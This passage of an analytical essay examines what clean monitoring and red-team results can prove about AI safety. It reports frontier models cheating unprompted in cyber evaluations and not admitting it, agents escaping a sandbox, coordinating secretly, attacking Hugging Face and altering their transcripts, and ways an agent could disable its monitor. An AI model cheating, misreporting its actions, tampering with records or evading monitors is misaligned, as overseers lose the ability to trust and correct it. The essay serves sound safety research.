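The false alarm rates also make the miss rates hard to apply to real monitoring. With a false alarm rate of 36%, Gemini 2.5 Flash would flag about 3.6 million of the 10 million runs in the example above. No company could review that many, so the monitor would have to flag far fewer runs, and it would then probably miss more faults than it did in the benchmark.

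### Cheating in AISI's cyber evaluations

AISI has tested how well overseers can catch newer models breaking rules on their own initiative. In its cybersecurity evaluations, a model must hack a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters, while staying within a set scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating when it goes outside that scope or breaks an explicit rule, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system that is not the target.

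*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five models tested tried to cheat in some of their runs without being prompted to. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often than others. AISI takes this as a sign that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not only on its ability.

AISI then examined two low-effort ways to detect cheating, the first of which was to ask the model. Models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often said it was permitted, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it followed the rules.

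The second was to read the model's written reasoning, which often didn't mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action, because it decides at each step how much to write. In other cases the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead, so a monitor could have found evidence in the reasoning. AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so this part of the study covers only the other three models.

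AISI counted the attempts with a language model that read both the reasoning and the actions. AISI staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated its miss rate on cheating that people had found by hand. That estimate is probably too low, because cheating that people can find is likely to be easier for a monitor to find too.

AISI calls its counts lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some attempts. This holds only if the monitor misses more cheating runs than it wrongly flags honest ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs involve cheating and the monitor catches 80 of them. With a 1% false alarm rate, it would also flag nine honest runs, for a total of 89, below the true number. With a 5% rate, it would flag 45 honest runs, and the total of 125 would be too high. AISI's work on false alarms therefore supports its claim, although that work may also have caused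 the monitor to miss more cheating.

AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for the capability results it publishes. It states that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated in those results without AISI catching it. AISI could say the same if a cheat had got past both the monitor and the reviewers, so the strength of the statement depends on the share of cheating that the two together catch.

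In one case, the warning came from a different source, a security alert. AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task so that no model could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually triggered the alert by running code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. Such an alert depends on what reaches the network, so it can work even when the model's reasoning and its own account reveal nothing.

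Measured recall can also go out of date. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) uses AISI's pre-release tests of new models to track the properties that make models possible to monitor. It reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the same finding for a wider audience. Training can cause some of the decline, because it may teach a model to stop revealing what a monitor looks for.

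The number of flags can stay steady while a monitor catches a smaller share of misbehavior. If one model misbehaves in 100 runs and the monitor catches 80% of them, it raises 80 true flags. If the next model misbehaves in 200 runs and the monitor catches only 40%, it again raises 80 true flags, but it misses 120 cases instead of 20.

### OpenAI's five months of monitoring

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from its monitor for the coding agents its staff use. Over five months, the monitor had processed tens of millions of trajectories (records of individual agent runs). IT Brief UK reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed these alerts. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent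 scheming, where an agent consistently pursues a hidden aim.

Coverage and escalation look strong in this record. OpenAI said that the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that the system sent higher-severity cases for human review within 30 minutes. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, could read everything the agent had seen, reasoned and done.

There is less evidence about detection. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. This shows good recall for problems that people notice, but both the employees and the monitor could miss a subtle problem. The deliberate tests would reveal more if OpenAI had published how many it ran, because recall can't be calculated from only the tests that raised an alert.

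OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in well over 10 million trajectories, so it gave false alarms at that level on at most about one sound run in 10,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged more than a third of the acceptable responses in AutoMonitor-Bench. OpenAI's monitor is a stronger model with more context, which may explain much of the difference. But a high threshold for moderate alerts would also keep their number low, and it would lower recall. The total number of alerts is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

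The absence of alerts at the highest severity level also depends on how the monitor grades what it finds. If it graded a serious case as moderate, there would be no alert at that level, though a reviewer might still recognise the case as serious. The record is good evidence that OpenAI's coding agents were not scheming in ways that were plain from their reasoning or actions, but weaker evidence that none were scheming while concealing their aims. Even if the monitor caught every serious case, finding none would only put an upper limit on how common they are.

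### How much the monitor covered

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how two outsiders, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, later tested the wider system from 21 July to 11 August. They wanted to know what fraction of agents' activity the system monitored and whether an agent could disable or subvert it. They could read OpenAI's code and the monitor's prompts, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

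Monitoring coverage depended on how staff ran the agents. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR estimated 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that reached the models through the Responses API, a general programming interface, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%. That range applies only to models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, and METR stressed that it is very uncertain in both directions.

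If the later steps had the 80% and 90% rates assumed at the start of this section, effective recall would be about 71% for Codex traffic and between 54% and 68% for the other class. These figures assume that the monitor reads all eligible traffic and that faults are spread evenly. The 99.2% is slightly lower than OpenAI's 99.9% from March, but the two figures are for different dates and may have been counted differently, so the difference doesn't mean that either is wrong.

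The exercise also uncovered several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. Finding these vulnerabilities is not evidence that any agent exploited them. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). All of these findings apply to the system as it was up to and including 21 July. OpenAI was expanding it at the time, and METR did not establish how much the expanded system covers.

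### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software vulnerabilities. Some of its tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but from 8 July about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board they had set up themselves. By 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the program scoring their work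 operated.

This does not contradict the March record, which covers an earlier period and internal coding work. The July agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI says in its technical report that it had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In its first public statement, OpenAI said the evaluation ran without the classifiers that normally stop models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. Those classifiers are separate from the monitor for coding agents, so their absence does not show whether that monitor read these runs.

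OpenAI says it detected the unexpected behaviour itself and then investigated. It also says its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, the main failure was that those guardrails were not running where the incident happened, so their effective recall there was zero. But OpenAI's claim about the guardrails concerns a known incident, examined afterwards, and is weak evidence of how often they would catch a different one.

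Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the attack or failed to act on them. In May, agents used Artifactory, the software that supplies them with code packages, to communicate in unexpected ways. In early July, they compromised it and caused an outage. Outages usually have ordinary causes, so one caused by agents is easy to misread unless somebody investigates why it happened.

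The incident also exposed a weakness in any monitor that relies on transcripts, because agents can alter them. The agents believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had found their answers, so they researched ways to change the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. As far as these researchers know, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

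An altered transcript still counts as covered, even though the monitor has not seen everything the agent did. The true share may also be higher than 7%, because the figure leaves out any alterations that the analysis missed. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues delegated much of this analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

After the incident, OpenAI planned tighter security for its research systems, more monitoring of agents' reasoning and a more centralised process for responding to incidents. The first change makes a breakout less likely, the second addresses detection, and the third addresses how people respond to a warning.

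### When an agent weakens its own monitor

A monitor also stops raising warnings if an agent disables it, which Rein and Kaufman examined at OpenAI. As with GitLab's backup warnings, the absence of warnings would then provide no information, whatever the agent's motive. The agent's assurance that the monitor was still running would be weak evidence, since the models in AISI's study did not consistently admit to cheating.

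As with a nightly check, an unusual lack of alerts can be a sign that a monitor has stopped. A thousand moderate alerts in five months is between six and seven a day. If they arrived independently and at a steady rate, a day without any would happen by chance only about once in two years, so a single quiet day would justify checking whether the monitor still worked. But alerts from deliberate tests probably come in bursts, which would make quiet days more common.

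This method is much less useful when an agent weakens the monitoring of only its own runs. The other agents would keep producing alerts, so the total would hardly change. To notice the gap, the company would have to compare a list of all runs with a list of those the monitor read, and keep both lists where the agents cannot edit them.

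## What a run without failures can prove

Suppose a monitor reads 10,000 of an agent's runs and flags none of them. If the agent could have failed in any run, and the monitor would have caught every failure, this record puts an upper limit on how often the agent is likely to fail. It can't show that the agent never fails, because an agent that fails once in a million runs would almost certainly produce the same record.

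To find the limit, let p be the chance of a failure in one trial and n the number of trials. If the trials are independent and p stays the same, the chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. The highest p that survives satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

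p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch and colleagues urge surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out only rates above about 3%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for more than 30 cases. At 30 cases, it gives an upper limit of 10%, and the exact limit is 9.5%.

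For the agent with 10,000 clean runs, the limit is 3 failures in 10,000. The RAND Corporation used the same calculation in a well-known estimate, cited by Strigini (2021), that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million test miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more than about one death per 100 million miles.

The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of producing the clean record, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It does not mean that the rate is 95% likely to be below the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. Someone who began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely can be about 95% sure that the rate is below the limit, but someone with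 good reason to expect a high rate should be less sure.

### A check that misses some failures

If a check examines only some of the runs and misses some of the failures in them, a run produces a true warning with probability p × coverage × recall. Putting this in place of p gives

p ≈ 3 / (n × coverage × recall)

With 10,000 runs, 80% coverage and 50% recall, the limit is 3/4,000, or 7.5 failures in 10,000 instead of 3. As recall falls towards zero, the limit disappears:

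| Recall (10,000 runs, 80% coverage) | Highest failure rate that the clean record allows |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.7 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 7.5 in 10,000 |
| 5% | 75 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,700 in 10,000 |
| 0.03% | no limit |

In the last row, even an agent that failed in every run would have more than a 5% chance of a clean record.

Vets have long used the same formula to decide whether a region is free of a cattle disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches…* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes this as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". Vets choose a low level of infection, p, and calculate the chance that n tests would find at least one case at that level, which is 1 − (1 − p × sensitivity)^n. They usually ignore false alarms, because someone follows up every positive test until it is confirmed or ruled out.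 An overseer of AI systems can also ignore false alarms if people investigate every flag. But a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a real failure lowers recall, so the formula's sensitivity term must be the recall of the whole process of detecting, reviewing and reporting failures.

Recall differs between kinds of failure. If a monitor never catches deliberate concealment, a run with no detected failures puts no limit on how often concealment happens. Recall is also an estimate. When a language model does the judging, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring its error rates on examples that people have also labelled. If the judge catches 10 of 20 known failures, its recall could plausibly be as low as 30%, and using that figure raises the limit from 7.5 to about 12 in 10,000.

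### How long a clean record is likely to last

A user may care less about a system's failure rate than about whether it will fail in the next month. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered this question for a program that has run for a time T without failing. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate λ, so the chance of surviving for a time T is e^(−λT).

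They also assumed that, before the test, every value of λ from zero upward was equally plausible. By Bayes' theorem, each rate then gains weight in proportion to how well it predicts the clean record. After scaling so that the weights add up to 1, the probability density of λ is T × e^(−λT). For any given λ, the chance of surviving a further time t is e^(−λt). Averaging this over all the rates gives

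∫ T × e^(−λT) × e^(−λt) dλ = T / (T + t)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of surviving another 9,000. Its chance is 95% only for the next 53 hours.

This result agrees with the rule of three, though it may seem much gloomier. The same calculation gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/T. A program with a failure rate of 3/T would have only a 5% chance of surviving another period of length T, so we can be fairly sure that the rate is below 3/T and still face even odds of a failure in that period.

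The prior is questionable. It gives as much weight to rates between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour as to rates between zero and one, and Littlewood and Strigini call it "rather unrealistic". They used it because a more common way to express ignorance, a density proportional to 1/λ, gives no usable forecast when there have been no failures. A density proportional to 1/√λ gives a forecast of the square root of T/(T + t), which raises the chance of surviving an equal period from 50% to 71%. The figure therefore depends on what "no other knowledge" means. Under either prior, a clean record supports forecasts over periods similar to its length, but not over periods a thousand times longer.

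Prior knowledge can extend the forecast, but the forecast then depends mostly on that knowledge. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an assessor wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the program already had a 45.8% chance before the test, so the test added only about four percentage points.

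A developer's track record has similar limits. If a method has succeeded in all n past projects, and every success rate was equally plausible at the start, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is about 92%, provided the next project resembles the earlier ones.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an aircraft system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. That is 1.14 million years of testing with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. By the rule of three, demonstrating the requirement with 95% confidence would take about three times as many hours, all without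 a failure.

Faster testing can help. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. Computers have since made very large simulated tests practical. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that judges the answers is trustworthy. In the formula for an imperfect check, if the check has zero recall for a fault, increasing n a thousandfold adds no evidence that the fault is absent.

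### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know something about the failure rate before testing starts, but rarely enough to assign a probability to every possible value. Zhao and colleagues warn that filling the gaps with a mathematically convenient prior adds assumptions that nobody has justified. When testing produces few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the conclusion.

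Conservative Bayesian inference has roots in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). It requires only beliefs that the assessor can defend. An assessor might be 80% sure, from experience with similar systems, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit this belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

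Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest rate the belief allows, and the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but failures are hardest to notice. Writing θ for the 80%, ε for 1 in 10,000 and p for 1 in 1,000, the confidence after n clean trials is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

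After 1,000 clean trials, the assessor's confidence has risen from 80% to 91%. Reaching 95% takes 1,731 clean trials, compared with 2,995 under the rule of three for a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000. Fewer trials are needed because the assessor was already 80% confident at the start. An assessor who started at 50% would need 3,270.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest chance of future failure-free operation that is consistent with an assessor's beliefs. If those beliefs don't restrict the prior, that chance is zero, because an assessor who was certain that the system nearly always fails would attribute any clean record to luck. T/(T + t) is therefore not a worst case.

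An assumption that looks cautious can still be too optimistic. Strigini (2025) considers an assessor who is 90% sure that a system fails in 1 mission in 10 million, and allows a 10% chance that it fails in 1 in 100. The overall chance that a mission fails is then about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the worse possibility. After 500 missions without failure, this drops to about 7 in a million, because a system that fails once in 100 missions would rarely survive so many. If the worse possibility were instead a system that fails once in 500 missions, the overall chance after the same run would be about 80 in a million, more than ten times as high. Such a system often survives 500 missions, so the run is weaker evidence against it.

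Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst prior depends on the record and on the claim, so no single prior is safe for every purpose. Missing detail in the record is also a problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), by the same two researchers, examines logs that record when a car's safety classifier failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Even deliberately cautious use of such logs can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

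*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because cautious figures can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an old system is known to fail 2% of the time, and a new one has run 100 trials without a failure. A manager who treats the rule-of-three limit of 3% as the new system's failure rate will keep the old one. But if every failure rate was equally plausible before the trials, the new system's expected rate is about 1%. The argument is sound for choosing between systems, where errors in either direction matter. A conservative bound is more useful to a regulator who must judge a developer's claim without trusting the developer's prior.

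Aviation builds up evidence of safety in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that a new aircraft type initially needs only enough evidence to support, say, six months of flights by a small fleet. If those flights go well, they support a longer period with a larger fleet. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose releasing new systems this way. By the T/(T + t) formula, staging a release doesn't change the chance of completing it without a failure. But if a failure comes early, fewer people are exposed to it, and the operator can stop the release.

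### Clean red-team evaluations

In red-teaming, testers try to make an AI model produce harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule of three to such tests. One widely used set, AdvBench, contains 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, its failure rate on such prompts is at most 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, with 95% confidence. But a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59% chance (0.999^520) of passing all 520.

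Kaur also asks how well the test can distinguish a given failure rate from half that rate, since a 50% reduction is a common claim in safety reports. The table gives the likelihood ratio for each result, which is the probability of that result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower rate. A ratio below 1 favours the lower rate.

| Rates compared | Expected failures in 520 prompts | Ratio for no failures | Ratio for one failure |
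|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 5.2 and 2.6 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 2.6 and 1.3 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.52 and 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.052 and 0.026 | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A run without failures is strong evidence against a 1% failure rate. If the two rates were equally likely beforehand, it lowers the chance of the 1% rate from 50% to 7%. A single failure would also favour the lower rate, though less strongly, because a model that fails 1% of the time would be expected to fail about five times.

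At a rate of 0.01%, a clean result lowers the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to 49%, because both models would nearly always pass. One failure is much stronger evidence and raises the chance to 66%. At a rate of about 0.13%, the two results are equally strong evidence in opposite directions.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and the formula (1 − p)^n reproduces both the limit and the ratios. The ratio for a clean result depends on which models are compared. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts is easier to distinguish from one that never fails than from one that fails half as often. Comparing it with a model that never fails gives a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77, which is still weak evidence.

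The number of prompts needed grows as failures become rarer. To cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold, a test without failures needs 458 prompts if that rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. Kaur assumes that no benchmark can exceed 100,000 independent prompts. If so, a test without failures can't even halve the odds of the higher rate when that rate is below about 0.0014%. A developer with more computing power could run more prompts, but would struggle to keep them independent.

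Showing that one model is safer than another is harder than putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate. A tester who sees no failures in 299 prompts can rule out a 1% failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time, the tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model.

### Why a sharper test beats a larger one

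How strongly a clean result supports safety depends on how differently safe and unsafe models perform on the test. Suppose a skilled team's attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1), or 1/9, meaning that failure is one-ninth as likely with an unsafe model as with a safe one. This is the usual formula for the absence of a warning, with the campaign's success rates in place of recall and the false alarm rate. If the team instead used a fixed set of prompts, to which unsafe models gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time and safe models 0.05%, it would need about 4,400 clean answers to get equally strong evidence.

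However often the campaign succeeds against unsafe models, its failure is evidence of safety only if it succeeds less often against safe ones. If it succeeds against 85% of safe models, one failed campaign has a ratio of only 0.67, and five have a combined ratio of 0.13, which is still weaker evidence than a single failure of the sharper campaign. Developers who publish only an attack's success rate against unsafe models therefore leave out its success rate against safe ones, which readers also need to interpret a failure.

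Kaur's percentages are illustrative and do not come from real campaigns. To estimate how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, testers need a model they know is unsafe. But a model that recognises the test may resist better than the known unsafe model did, so the estimate could be too high. Testers should also count an expert's series of a hundred prompts as one trial if the expert chose each prompt in light of the last answer.

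A clean campaign also can't show that a model is incapable of something, however many attempts it includes, because a different approach might have succeeded. One reproducible harmful answer is enough to prove that the model can produce it.

### Prompts that resemble one another

Test authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. Five hundred such prompts contain less information than five hundred unrelated ones. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect:

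design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

Here m is the number of prompts in each family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. If 520 prompts form families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 274. The rule of three then gives a limit of 1.1% instead of 0.57%. If the correlation were 1, the effective sample size would be 52, the number of families, and the limit would be close to 6%.

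Kaur notes that the design effect is only a rough guide for this purpose. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from family to family, gives a limit of about 0.82% for the same families and a correlation of 0.1. Under both methods, a clean result is weaker evidence when prompts are similar. Clustered failures leave more families with no failures, so a clean record is more likely at the same overall failure rate.

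A model's output is partly random, so a prompt that produces harm in 5% of attempts will pass a single test 95% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates were near zero after a few attempts at each prompt, and that they rose and levelled off only with more attempts. About 5.5% of attempts failed even at the setting meant to remove most of the randomness. Testing many different prompts once each can still give a fair estimate of the average failure rate. Repeating prompts shows which ones are risky, but it doesn't replace testing different prompts.

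Readers can correct for this only if developers say what they counted. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. But the company sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. The share of harmful responses, which is what matters to users, is therefore unknown.

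### Tests unlike real use, and systems that change

A test without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test. Suppose 99% of real requests resemble the 520 test prompts and 1% are of a kind not in the test. The 0.57% limit applies only to the first group, and the model might fail on every request in the second. Its overall failure rate could then be almost 1.6%.

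Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 to 0.19 for similarity to each other, but less than 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. This doesn't show that the benchmarks are badly designed, because they were meant to imitate attackers and the queries came mostly from ordinary users. Researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks to find out how closely the prompts resemble them, and Kaur knows of none.

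The formulas also assume that the system stays the same during testing. Developers often fix a failure and test again, but a fix can introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that the only way to be confident in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same 520 prompts, those prompts are no longer a random sample of what it might face, and the 0.57% limit doesn't apply.

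However, discarding all earlier evidence after a change would be wasteful. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) use conservative Bayesian inference to estimate how much of it still counts. In their example, a self-driving car has driven through the winter without a failure and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% sure that summer conditions are no more dangerous, because they include fewer hazardous situations. Given this belief and some assumptions about the car's reliability, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide as much evidence as about 120 failure-free summer ones. The car doesn't change in this example, and the researchers leave software updates to future work, so a developer can't use this figure to decide how much an old model's clean record should count for a new one.

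## Safety cases built on clean results and no incidents

In industries such as aviation, rail and nuclear power, engineers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some AI developers have begun to do the same. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into three parts. The claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack". The evidence consists of facts, such as test results. The argument explains why those facts support the claim. When the evidence is that nothing went wrong, the case can fail even if the facts are beyond dispute, because the argument may give them too much weight.

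Two arguments of this kind are common. The inability argument is that evaluations found no dangerous capability, so the system is too weak to do the harm. The operating-record argument is that earlier systems caused no known harm, so the next one is safe. The strength of either argument depends on whether an unsafe system would have produced the same record. If it would have, the absence of warnings has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and gives nobody a reason to change their mind about the system's safety. In 2025, a critic raised this question about the system card (a developer's published account of its tests) for Anthropic's Claude 4 models.

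### How an inability argument works

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual steps. A red team lists the ways the system, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe. Testing these directly would be dangerous, so the team designs safe proxy tasks that the system should manage if it could do the dangerous ones. The developer then shows that the system fails the proxy tasks, even after training on worked examples, and will keep failing them for as long as it is in use.

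UK AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* applies these steps to cyberattacks. It divides the risk into combinations of an attacker, a method and a target, such as an amateur using the system to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Evaluators only need to test the easiest combinations, because a system that can't manage those very likely can't manage harder ones. UK AISI points out that developers already make this argument implicitly whenever they cite capability evaluations to show that a system is safe.

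In these evaluations, a model's success on a proxy task is a warning sign of danger, and the result is clean if the model fails every task. The check's recall is the chance that a model with the dangerous capability would have completed enough of the tasks to alarm the evaluators.

### Google DeepMind's case against scheming

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a prominent inability argument in 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. The claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the time Google's leading model, could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by pursuing hidden aims. The reasoning has three steps:

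1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth, meaning the skill to get around oversight as well as the most capable humans could, and at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it can reason about itself and the setting it runs in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The evidence for the second step comes from five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two of the stealth evaluations and three of the situational awareness evaluations. Each pass is a warning, but Phuong and colleagues judged five out of a possible sixteen too few to be of concern.

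Phuong and colleagues defend the inability argument by pointing out that it doesn't require proof that a model's aims are good, which nobody yet knows how to provide. They regard the abilities their evaluations measure as prerequisites for scheming, so they expect a model that fails the evaluations to fail also at the harder task of scheming in a real company. They add that the argument still holds if one of its two branches is wrong, since a model without stealth is harmless in this respect however much it knows about its situation. They list weaknesses in their case but argue that it will hold in the near future. They also released the evaluations for others to use.

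Having two branches helps less if both could fail for the same reason. Suppose after the tests there is still a 10% chance that the model has enough stealth and a 10% chance that it has enough situational awareness. If these doubts are independent, the chance that it has both is 1%. But if half of each doubt comes from the possibility that the model was hiding its ability in both sets of tests, the chance is at least 5%.

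Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined the argument over three months in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They disputed both of its premises, though they praised its clear structure, thoughtful evaluations and openness about its own weaknesses, which they found unusual among public justifications for releasing a model.

They tested the first premise by looking for cases in which someone caused severe harm without much stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got through ordinary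 controls.

CrowdStrike is a stronger example than Knight Capital, whose loss was below Barrett and colleagues' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, and a saboteur would also have to hide an intention. But a saboteur could submit the same faulty update and call it a mistake, so controls that failed to stop the accident might well have failed to stop the sabotage too. The examples therefore weaken the claim that severe harm requires the stealth of the most skilled humans, but they do not show that a model with little stealth could repeatedly choose and carry out such an attack.

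To assess the second premise, Barrett and colleagues asked whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. They chose not to give numbers because the estimates would be subjective and the tests overlap. They judged that the results moderately support the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show these abilities on these tests, but only weakly support the claim that matters for safety, that the model lacks the abilities in real use. One reason is that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose.

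The review also has limits. Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which is harsh if it was only research. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. They attribute the gaps in the case to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

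A case like this also stops holding once models gain the abilities it assumes they lack. Barrett and colleagues note that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so developers are working to increase them. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said that the model almost always solved three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, although its stealth results were similar to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models from other companies have since shown considerable situational awareness in other tests, so a developer today would have to rest more of the argument on the part about stealth.

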